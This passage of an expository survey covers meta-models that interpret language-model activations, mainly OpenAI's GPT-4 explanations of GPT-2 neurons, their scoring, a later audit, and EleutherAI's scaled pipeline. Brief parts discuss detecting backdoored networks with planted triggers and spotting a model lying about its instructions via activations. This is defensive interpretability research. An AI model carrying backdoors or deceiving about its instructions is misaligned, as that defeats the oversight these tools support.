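# Meta-models that read another language model's activations: from neuron explanations to classifiers and activation-to-text models

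## What it means for one model to read another's activations

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the text that follows. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. These carry information about how the model is processing the text, and some of that information never appears in the reply. People cannot read activations directly because they are long lists of decimals. A meta-model is a second model that takes the internals of a first model, the target model, as input and outputs a statement about the target model. It can be as small as a classifier with one line of arithmetic or as large as the target model itself.

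Researchers have built several kinds of meta-model. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write short explanations of what each neuron, or single unit, in the older model GPT-2 responds to. Probes are small classifiers that learn to predict a label from activations. Other classifiers take as input all of a network's weights, the fixed numbers set by training. Activation oracles are language models trained further to answer questions about activations. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models. One describes an activation in free text, and the other turns the description back into the activation as a check.

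Reading a target model's activations is most appealing when its output doesn't help. Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024) point out in *Meta-Models* that if a model makes a false statement about something people cannot check, they cannot detect the falsehood from its output, but its activations might reveal it. In a simple example from their experiment, the target model's prompt contains the words "It was terrible!" as a verdict on a film.

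### From a sentence to half a million numbers

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. "It was terrible!" would typically become four tokens ("It", "was", "terrible" and "!"). Rarer words are split into smaller pieces. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the example of "photoperiodism", which may take several tokens. The model then looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. In the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's open model Llama, each vector has 4,096 entries.

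Nearly all current language models are transformers, which means that these vectors pass through a stack of layers with the same two-part design. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector at "terrible" can pick up from earlier text that "it" was a film. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, which Barez and colleagues write, leaving out some rescaling, as

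$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the sum of the first two terms. This running sum is the residual stream. After layer 15, the vector at "terrible" is the token's starting vector plus everything fifteen layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

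Neurons sit inside the MLP. The MLP multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result (in the original transformer, one that turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. Each number that comes out of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron. A neuron therefore has one activation per token, for example 0 on "It" and "was", 6.2 on "terrible" and 0.4 on "!". The word "activation" covers both a single number like this and a whole residual-stream vector at a given layer and token. The weights stay the same for every text, but the model computes new activations each time. Llama 8B has 32 layers, so four tokens produce 4 × 32 × 4,096 numbers in the residual stream alone, a little over half a million.

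Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, so researchers have turned from single neurons to directions, which are patterns spread across the whole activation vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises it for rebuilding the vector badly and for switching on many directions at once. Each direction is called an SAE feature. At the word "terrible", a feature for harsh judgements would ideally be switched on and nearly all the others would be at zero.

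Directions can also be used to change a model. Steering means adding a vector $v$ to the target model's activations while it runs, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to compute $v$ is to take the average activation on one set of texts, say friendly film reviews, and subtract the average on a contrasting set of hostile ones. Adding that vector to the activation at "terrible" should push the model's next sentence towards praise.

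Unlike steering, fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this with fewer computing resources by freezing an original weight matrix $W$ and learning two thin matrices whose product is added to $W$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a common rank (the thin matrices' shorter dimension) of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The activation oracle in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) is a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter, so one network can serve as the target with the adapter off and as the meta-model with it on.

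### The word, and the three choices behind every method

*Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (Langosco, Alex and colleagues, 2023) used "meta-model" in its original, narrower sense, for neural networks that take another network's weights as input. These meta-models examined small image classifiers, some with a backdoor, a planted flaw that makes a particular input pattern trigger an output the attacker chose. Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* mentions a more ambitious use by Langosco and colleagues, in which a meta-model takes networks compiled from program code and writes out code for them. Costarelli and colleagues then applied the term to a language model that takes activations as input, and counted OpenAI's neuron explanations as an early example of the same idea.

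Researchers still use the term "meta-model" loosely. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, apply it to a network that learns what realistic activations look like and generates new ones. That network is a different sort of tool because it outputs activations rather than statements about the target model. A sparse autoencoder is also different, since it splits a vector into parts that someone else has to interpret.

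Anyone who builds a meta-model in the sense of a reader has to settle what it reads, how that material gets into it, and what comes out. The combinations in use look like this for the sample sentence, with invented outputs:

| Meta-model | What it reads | How it enters | What might come out for "It was terrible!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron explainer | One neuron's activation on each token | As written numbers in a prompt | "Words of harsh judgement" |
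| Probe | One vector, for instance the one at "!" | As input to a classifier | "Negative", with probability 0.97 |
| Whole-network classifier | All the weights | As input to a classifier | Nothing on this sentence; a label for the network, such as "backdoored" |
| Activation oracle | One vector or many | By injection, beside a question | "No", to the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" |
| Natural language autoencoder | One vector | By injection, beside a fixed instruction | A few lines about a disappointed viewer who will probably give reasons next |

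What a meta-model reads limits what it can find. In a language model of this type, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at "It" cannot contain information about the later word "terrible", while the vector at "!" can. Reading the vectors from all four tokens avoids this limit but also gives the meta-model more of the original wording, which matters a great deal when trying to determine where an answer came from. The target model's weights are the same whether it is processing a film review or a tax form, so a meta-model that reads only weights can only report properties of the network that don't depend on the current input.

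The simplest way to show a model another model's activations is to write them out as numbers in text. In *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe giving the explaining model a sequence of tokens, each with the neuron's activation on it, and asking for a short description of what the neuron fires on. In the sample sentence, "terrible" would appear next to 6.2. Any capable language model can attempt this without special training because the task is ordinary text. But the method seems unlikely to work for a residual-stream vector, which would add 4,096 numbers with no obvious individual meaning for each token. A probe can handle such a vector. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability.

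Injection puts the vector itself into the meta-model's forward pass at a placeholder token in the prompt. The meta-model, itself a language model, then processes the vector together with the surrounding words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses a question mark as the placeholder. For three vectors from a film review, the prompt names the layer they came from, has three placeholders in a row, and ends with a question about whether the sentiment is positive.

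A classifier's label is easy to score, but it answers only the question the classifier was trained on. A question-answering meta-model lets the user ask something new each time, but the question gives away a possible answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an audit of a model that kept treating an English-speaking user as Russian. If a question-answering meta-model had been asked whether the model represented the user as Russian, it could have guessed a plausible answer from the question. A meta-model that writes free descriptions gets no such hint and can mention things nobody thought to ask about, but the user has to separate its true claims from confabulations, which are specific, plausible but false claims. An example would be naming the film's director in a description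 of "It was terrible!"

### The missing answer key

There is no list of correct answers to compare a meta-model's output with. A reader can see that "It was terrible!" is a negative remark, but that doesn't establish what the 4,096 numbers at the exclamation mark contain. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write, "We lack ground truth for the information encoded in an activation in general." Researchers therefore rely on special cases. They can choose texts that already have a label, give the target model an instruction and ask the meta-model about it, or fine-tune a secret into the target model and check whether the meta-model's output mentions it.

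These cases are much weaker than a real answer key. When the answer follows from the text, a correct output does not show that the meta-model found anything beyond the text. It may have recovered the words "It was terrible!" from the vectors and judged them as any reader would, a shortcut called text inversion. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, give this as one reason such oracles are hard to evaluate, along with their tendency to hallucinate and answer vaguely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all of their tests with known answers. They use those tests to compare versions of their own method, and the tests can support little more than that.

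Wrong answers are ambiguous too. If an oracle fails to report that the sentence is negative, the activation may lack that information, or the oracle may be unable to put it into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* therefore treats the presence of information in an activation and the oracle's ability to express it as separate properties.

The shortage of answers also affects training, because a meta-model that learns from worked examples can only learn from cases where somebody knows the answer, and in most of the interesting cases nobody does. The difference between two kinds of test therefore matters a lot. An in-distribution test uses new examples of the same sort as the training examples, and an out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ in kind. For a probe trained on film reviews, new film reviews are in-distribution, while a model lying about its instructions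 is out-of-distribution.

A meta-model can score much higher on data similar to its training data than on data that differs from it. The backdoor detector of Langosco and colleagues was right more than 99% of the time when the trigger patterns came from the same distribution as those in training, but for backdoors outside it they claim only "some success". Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on fairly simple tasks, such as answering yes/no questions about texts and predicting nearby words, and then tested them on models with fine-tuned secrets that appear nowhere in the input. A good result on such a test is much more informative than a high score on held-out film reviews, because the oracle can't copy the answer from the input and the test is closer to a situation in which somebody would want the tool.

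### Encoded is not the same as used

Suppose a user asks the target model how many words are in "It was terrible!". The residual stream very likely still encodes the remark's negative sentiment, and a probe could detect it. But the correct answer, three, does not depend on sentiment. A meta-model that reported "negative sentiment" would describe the activation correctly but would not help explain the reply.

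Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe the same problem in neuroscience. Experimenters can decode the category of an object a person is looking at from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. Barez and colleagues write that a vector in a language model can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

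In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), the experimenters trained a linear probe on a target model's final layer to predict the right answer on trials where the model had given a wrong one. In one condition the probe succeeded 73.9% of the time, against about 2% for guessing. The correct value was in the residual stream, in a form that a linear classifier could extract, but the model output something else.

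Activations can also affect a model's answer when probes decode little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects in images. At the middle layers, probes found little information about the count at the positions showing the objects, but swapping in activations from another image at those positions flipped the answer. At the last layer, probes decoded the count very well from the same positions, but the swap no longer changed the answer. The paper tests a single task, so language models may not show the same pattern at the same layers. Still, the result rules out using a probe's accuracy as a measure of importance.

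A probe that predicts behaviour well may still rely on information that the model does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a language model's activations into SAE features and ranked them first by how closely they matched the probe's weights, then by how much a small change in each would shift the model's choice between "True" and "False". Many of the features that the probe relied on reflected the behaviour but did not cause it.

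The usual remedy is to intervene. Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected. For the sample sentence, one could subtract the direction for negative sentiment at "terrible" and "!" and see whether the model's continuation is still negative about the film. If it becomes positive, that is decent evidence that the direction matters. It doesn't explain the model's normal computation, though. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector can shift several features at once or get its effect by a route that the model does not normally take. A null result is also ambiguous, because when researchers disable attention heads, later parts of the network can partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. The continuation may therefore stay negative even if the model normally uses the direction.

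## GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2023)

In May 2023, Steven Bills and nine colleagues at OpenAI released a short English explanation for each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights. Until then, people had mostly inspected neurons by hand, which doesn't scale to networks with tens of billions of weights. GPT-4 both wrote and tested the explanations. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe this procedure as the dominant framework for automated work of this kind. But most of the explanations scored badly, and an audit later in 2023 found serious errors even in those that scored best.

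### Writing the explanation

Before GPT-4 explained any neurons, OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data through the model, each 64 tokens long, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). OpenAI recorded how strongly every neuron activated on every token and picked the five excerpts with the highest activations for each neuron.

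Zhang and Wang describe how the activations are then turned into text. Negative values become zero, and positive values become whole numbers on a scale from 0 to 10. Each token goes on its own line, followed by a tab and its number. For a neuron that responds to harsh judgements, an excerpt from a film review might show a long run of zeros and then "terrible" with a 10. If a neuron is active on fewer than a fifth of the tokens, the prompt lists only the non-zero pairs so that GPT-4 can focus on them. The prompt also includes a few solved examples from other neurons and averages about 2,300 tokens. GPT-4 completes it with a short phrase. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* quotes one that names "movies, characters, and entertainment".

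GPT-4 reads the activations as numbers in ordinary text, so OpenAI did not train it for this task. It relies only on its general training and the solved examples in the prompt. It can only find patterns in the printed words and numbers, for one neuron at a time.

OpenAI deliberately showed GPT-4 only the excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly. Atkinson and Feucht report that these excerpts led to better explanations than random ones. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), adding more excerpts didn't significantly improve the scores, and including tokens with lower activations reduced them.

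Looking only at a neuron's top activations may miss what it does at lower ones. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the neurons of an image classifier one at a time and measured how its predictions changed. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only about 1.5% of its total effect. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The effects of a language model's neurons may be distributed differently, but five excerpts out of 60,000 is an even smaller fraction than 0.2%.

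### Simulating the neuron from its explanation

A fluent explanation can still be wrong, so the next step tests whether it predicts the neuron's activations. In a separate call, GPT-4 acts as what OpenAI called the simulator. It receives the explanation and a new excerpt, without the true activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token from 0 to 10. GPT-4 gives a probability to each of the eleven possible numbers, and a program can average the numbers, weighted by these probabilities, to get a single prediction.

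The score is the Pearson correlation between the simulated activations $s_i$ and the true activations $a_i$, where $i$ runs over the tokens and a bar marks an average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(a_i - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2 \; \sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}}$$

It is 1 when the two lists rise and fall in perfect proportion and about 0 when they are unrelated. Take the five tokens of "The plot was awful." and three candidate explanations, all with invented numbers:

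| Token | True activation | Simulated from "words of harsh judgement" | Simulated from "words about stories" | Simulated from "words typical of film reviews" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| plot | 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| was | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| awful | 8 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| . | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.97** | **0.00** | **0.79** |

For "words of harsh judgement", the simulated and true lists both average 2. Multiplying the two lists' deviations from 2 at each token and adding the products gives 60. The squared deviations add up to 80 for the simulated list and 48 for the true one, so the score is 60 divided by the square root of 80 × 48, or 0.97.

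The score of 0.79 is more worrying because "words typical of film reviews" is much too broad an explanation. It leads the simulator to predict a 10 on "plot", where the neuron barely responds, but it still scores well because the simulator correctly predicts the peak and all the zeros. The research group EleutherAI later criticised simulation scoring for this leniency towards broad explanations. The correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so halving every number in a simulated column would leave its score unchanged.

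Neurons tend to activate rarely, so a few random excerpts may contain little or no strong activation to predict. OpenAI therefore computed two versions of the score. The "random-only" version uses five random excerpts, and the "top-and-random" version adds five excerpts on which the neuron is highly active. The second version is less noisy, but it favors explanations that fit the neuron's strongest activations, which are also what GPT-4 was given when it wrote the explanations.

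Oikarinen and Weng point out that when GPT-4 is both explainer and simulator, an explanation could use a word in a private or mistaken sense and still score highly if the simulator interpreted the word the same way. OpenAI had considered a version of this problem and, according to Atkinson and Feucht, found that people also preferred the higher-scoring explanations. This makes it unlikely that private meanings explain the high scores in general, but the explainer and simulator could still share a misunderstanding about a particular neuron.

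### The ablation score

A correlation treats a mistake on a token where the neuron matters in the same way as a mistake where it doesn't. OpenAI's more demanding standard was to put the simulated activations into GPT-2 in place of the real ones and see how much its predictions changed. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula for this ablation score:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

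Here $m(x)$ is the target model's next-token probabilities at each position in a text $x$. In $m(x, n = s(x))$, the simulated values replace the activations of neuron $n$, while in $m(x, n = \mu)$ the neuron's average activation $\mu$ replaces them at every position. AvgJSD is the average over positions of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over texts.

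The fraction compares the damage done by the simulated neuron with the damage done by a neuron stuck at its average. Suppose that fixing the neuron at its average shifts GPT-2's predictions by 0.010 and that using the simulated values shifts them by 0.004. The ablation score is then 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A perfect simulation would score 1, and one no better than the constant average would score 0. Worse simulations would go below zero. (Natural language autoencoders rely on a related check.)

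Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute because the target model has to run again with altered activations for each neuron and text, while a correlation only compares two lists of numbers. OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable proxy for the ablation score. This made it practical to score 307,200 neurons, but nearly all the published scores therefore measure only how well an explanation predicts activations, not what the neuron does to GPT-2's output.

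### What the scores showed

Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took such a score as a sign that the explanation covers most of what makes the neuron respond strongly, at least in GPT-4's judgement. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces a well-matched example, a layer 5 neuron that GPT-4 explained as responding to citations. OpenAI described most of the well-explained neurons as "not very interesting".

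The explanations scored poorly on average, at 0.15 according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so a score of 0.15 corresponds to about 2%, compared with 64% for a score of 0.8.

Lee and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the procedure on ten random neurons from each of the 48 layers. With GPT-4 as the explainer and a smaller model as the simulator, explanations written with OpenAI's original prompt scored 0.12 on average. They also tried simpler layouts, such as the plain excerpt followed by a list of its most strongly activating words. These improved the explanations from the weaker GPT-3.5 but made no statistically significant difference with GPT-4, so the original prompt's awkward columns of tokens and numbers were probably not what limited GPT-4's explanations.

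Explanation scores fell in later layers, and most of the 1,000 best-explained neurons were in the early layers. Scores also fell sharply as the target model grew. OpenAI suggested that larger models might score worse because their later layers are harder to explain. Whatever the cause, the drop was a problem for the project, which eventually aimed to interpret the company's largest models.

Explanations improved slowly as the explainer model got larger, and people still wrote better ones than GPT-4. People were also better at predicting a neuron's activations from an explanation, so some sound explanations may have scored low because GPT-4 failed to apply them. OpenAI also raised scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Training target models with a different nonlinear function in the MLP raised scores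 too.

The team found some of the more interesting neurons, including ones for similes, by comparing neurons with a lookup table that predicts the same activation for a token wherever it appears. A neuron that the table can't account for must be responding to context. Explanations of real neurons usually can't be checked against a known answer, so the team also wrote "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns with a known meaning. Lee and colleagues used all 19 puzzles to compare prompts, but with so few cases, their results were of borderline statistical significance.

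OpenAI published the activations and explanations. According to project notes copied on Ecosyste.ms, the team announced in August 2023 that it had run GPT-2 with a slightly different version of its nonlinear function. In a smaller GPT-2 model, the median error in the activations was 0.009, and 99% of the errors were below 0.084. The model behaved very similarly with both versions of the function, according to the notes.

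### Looking for directions that are easier to explain

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which might be why a single short phrase describes them poorly. OpenAI tested this idea by looking for combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could explain better. Such a combination, or direction, gives each neuron in a layer a weight, and its activation on a token is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations.

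The search starts from a random direction. GPT-4 explains it and simulates its activations from the explanation, as it would for a neuron. The procedure then holds the simulated activations fixed and changes the direction's weights slightly so that its real activations correlate better with the simulated ones. The correlation is a smooth function of the weights, so gradient methods can find the best change. GPT-4 then explains the adjusted direction, and the cycle repeats.

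In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Atkinson and Feucht note that 0.718 is higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons that the original method explained. GPT-4 and the scoring procedure were the same in both cases, so much of the problem seems to have come from explaining single neurons. Later researchers reached a similar conclusion and turned to SAE features.

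The comparison somewhat favors the directions, because OpenAI adjusted them specifically to raise this score but left the neurons unchanged. A high score therefore shows that the layer contains directions whose activations GPT-4 can describe. The score is a correlation, so it can't show whether GPT-2 uses those directions in its own computation.

### Testing the best explanations word by word

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited the explanations that OpenAI's method rated most highly. They randomly sampled 300 of the about 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. They then tested explanations in an observational mode, which checks when a neuron activates, and an intervention mode, which checks whether changing the neuron's activation changes the model's answers.

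The observational mode treats an explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the explanation covers and nothing else. To look for missing activations, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence containing each. To look for unexpected activations, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fit the explanation. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and excluded the wrong or ambiguous ones.

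Precision, the share of examples fitting the explanation on which the neuron activated, averaged 0.64. Recall, the share of activating examples that fitted the explanation, averaged 0.50. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56. Pairing explanations with random neurons gave an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's explanations did capture something about their neurons. But even though these explanations came from the top 0.6% of the network, they missed half of the activating examples on average.

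The individual errors are more informative than the averages. GPT-4 explained one neuron as "days of the week". The neuron activated for "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening" but not for other days that did not follow "on", and it consistently activated for names like "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". GPT-4 explained another neuron as responding to small or minor changes, but the neuron was about as active for "drastic", "major" and "enormous". In most of the errors where a neuron activated unexpectedly, the extra words were unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of their own. Single neurons that represent several concepts would produce this pattern.

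The test is harsh because it counts any activation above zero. OpenAI claimed only that its best explanations covered most of a neuron's strongest behaviour, and some of the supposed errors may be weak responses that GPT-4 never saw. Weak responses can't explain the errors for the "minor changes" neuron, though, because that neuron activated strongly on words with the opposite meaning.

### How a wrong explanation gets a perfect score

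All 300 explanations had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's test, yet their F1 scores were mediocre. Among these explanations, the correlation between the OpenAI and F1 scores was −0.1. The narrow range of OpenAI scores would weaken any correlation, but the result gives no reason to trust an explanation that scored 0.95 more than one that scored 0.8.

Huang and colleagues explain the mismatch with a simple example. Imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000", which GPT-4 explains as "2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong. OpenAI's top-and-random score uses five excerpts with strong activations and five random ones. The strong excerpts all contain "2000", where the explanation is right, so the mistake comes to light only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If a fraction $p$ of all texts contain "2001", the chance of this is

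$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If $p$ is 1%, the test has a 4.9% chance of catching the error, so an explanation with a precision of 0.5 would get a perfect score about 95% of the time. For a rarer word, found in one text in a thousand, the chance of catching the error falls to about 1 in 200.

The calculation ignores that a text mentioning 2000 may well mention 2001 too, which would give another chance to catch the mistake. But random excerpts still rarely test the part of an explanation that covers rare words. If 1% of excerpts contain "2001", it would take 69 random excerpts to have an even chance of seeing it once. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by generating test sentences from the explanation, so about half of the sentences would contain "2001".

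### Swapping activations to test for effects

An explanation could predict a neuron's activations perfectly and still describe information that GPT-2 never uses. The audit's intervention mode tests whether the model uses the information by copying activations from one text to another. GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2000 is" with 2001, and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year that the model uses for this task, copying its activation from the 2000 sentence into the 2023 sentence should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. Huang and colleagues call this an interchange intervention.

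A single neuron was unlikely to hold all the information about a concept, so they grouped neurons with similar explanations. A few common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, covered about 80,000 of the explanations. For each concept they chose two tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense, and made 256 pairs of sentences. They then swapped the activations of a growing share of neurons, starting with those whose explanations matched the concept with the highest scores, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted.

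On every task except numbers, neurons chosen by their explanations did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Even on numbers, they did far worse than neurons chosen by a simple alternative, which picked those that were active on the relevant words and inactive on the others. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this criterion accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

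The failure with single neurons is weak evidence against GPT-4's explanations, because GPT-2 may just spread each concept over many neurons. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, because a plain measure of activation found many important neurons that GPT-4's explanations missed. The measure had an advantage, since it used the words in the test sentences, while GPT-4 had explained each neuron from unrelated texts. But for most of these tasks, someone who used the explanations to choose which neurons to edit would have done no better than by choosing at random.

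### The limits OpenAI stated itself

Much of this is consistent with what OpenAI wrote when it released the method. OpenAI warned that neurons may represent many distinct concepts, or concepts that people have no words for, and that a short phrase can't capture either. It also acknowledged that the method explains a neuron only in terms of the input text, not the neuron's effects on the rest of the network. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might help the model start the next word with a capital letter or count sentences, and the explanation "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

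OpenAI added that even a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation and could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. The audit found that explanations also failed on familiar text, as many of its counterexamples were ordinary sentences about weekdays or the economy. These errors appeared as soon as someone chose test words based on the explanation.

Huang and colleagues also question whether English is precise enough to explain neurons. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. Another explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. One could ask a person what they meant, but this method has no step for clarifying an explanation. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal medium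 such as a programming language might work better, though fewer people could read the explanations.

OpenAI hoped that its approach would eventually help detect dishonesty in models, but said that it still had "a long way to go". According to The Decoder, the company also pointed out that GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-2, and that if the explainer has to be that strong, people need a reason to trust it too. OpenAI hoped that smaller models, which people could trust, might be able to do the explaining.

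## How the neuron-explanation method was rebuilt, 2023 to 2026

According to *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025), researchers switched from single neurons to SAE features because the neurons' mixed meanings had limited the method. The switch improved the explanations but greatly increased the workload, since the SAE for a single layer can have more than 100,000 features.

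EleutherAI rebuilt OpenAI's 2023 pipeline to handle millions of features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through their target models and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then gave 40 excerpts to an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, and asked it for a short explanation. Each excerpt was running text with the active words marked and their activation strengths listed underneath, instead of OpenAI's columns of tokens and numbers.

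The researchers also stopped relying on the excerpts with the highest activations. For one feature, the top excerpts led to an explanation about buffers that separate or protect things. Excerpts from the whole activation range showed that the feature also responds to "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. For another feature, wider sampling turned a good explanation about food and leftovers into a vague one about prepositions and articles, but on average it raised the scores. SAE features scored well above neurons, even when the researchers counted only the most active neurons on each token.

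### Detection scoring

OpenAI's simulator had to predict the neuron's activation on every token. An SAE feature is zero on nearly all text, so the main thing to predict from an explanation is whether the feature is active at all. In detection scoring, a judge model therefore reads the explanation and a handful of texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature.

The judge's prompt includes a solved example for the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The last column here adds an invented judge who makes one mistake:

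| Excerpt is about | Correct answer | Judge's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A Patriots tight end | 1 | 1 |
| Month names in *The Lord of the Rings* | 0 | 0 |
| A college team's defensive end | 0 | 1 |
| Videos that can't carry ads | 0 | 0 |
| A tackle and a guard in an offensive line | 1 | 1 |

The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active texts that the judge accepts and the share of inactive texts that it rejects. In this example, it is (2/2 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. A judge that answered 1 every time would get 0.5. In the real test, Paulo and colleagues used 100 active and 100 inactive texts per feature. The median detection score was 0.74, compared with 0.51 for explanations assigned at random.

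In a related test, fuzzing, some words in each text are marked, and the task is to judge whether they are the ones the explanation describes. The two tests reveal different faults. One feature's explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because it identified the right words without the contexts in which they activate the feature. Fuzzing scores also had the highest rank correlation with human ratings of 81 explanations, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

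Like simulation, both tests tend not to catch explanations that are slightly too broad. In an example from EleutherAI, a feature activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is therefore too broad, but few random inactive texts would show this.

### Why it costs so much less

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Much of the saving comes from shorter prompts and answers. Scoring five excerpts took about 24,000 prompt tokens with simulation and 725 with detection. Detection also requires the judge model to return only five digits, instead of a value for every token.

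The rest of the saving comes from using a cheaper model, which is possible because detection is easier. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the new pipeline would cost $8,500, about 24 times less than before. Paulo and colleagues later compared the scoring methods on the same model and found detection about 30 times cheaper than token-by-token simulation. It was only about 6 times cheaper than a faster kind of simulation, but that method needs token probabilities, which providers of the leading closed models don't release.

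### Scoring a feature by its effect on the output

Detection, fuzzing and simulation all test what activates a feature, and some features have no simple trigger. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words associated with reputation, but Paulo and colleagues couldn't find a simple description of the texts that activate it. They call this an output feature and score it by intervention. They strengthen the feature while the target model writes, then measure how much more likely a scorer model finds the explanation after reading the result:

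$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the feature strengthened}) - \log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

Here $z$ is the explanation and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts. If the scorer gives "words about reputation" a log-probability of −20 after ordinary text and −17 after the altered text, that prompt contributes 3. A strong enough intervention can make any feature look easy to explain, because it makes the model repeat the same few words. Interventions are therefore comparable only when they shift the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount.

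In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, though the correlation was weak. Some features that look meaningless based on the text that activates them may therefore have an effect that is easy to describe.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler output score adopted from earlier work. A judge reads three sets of texts, one written with the target feature strengthened and two with random features strengthened, and picks the set that matches the explanation. A judge who guessed at random would be right a third of the time.

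### Replacing an SAE's encoder with explanations

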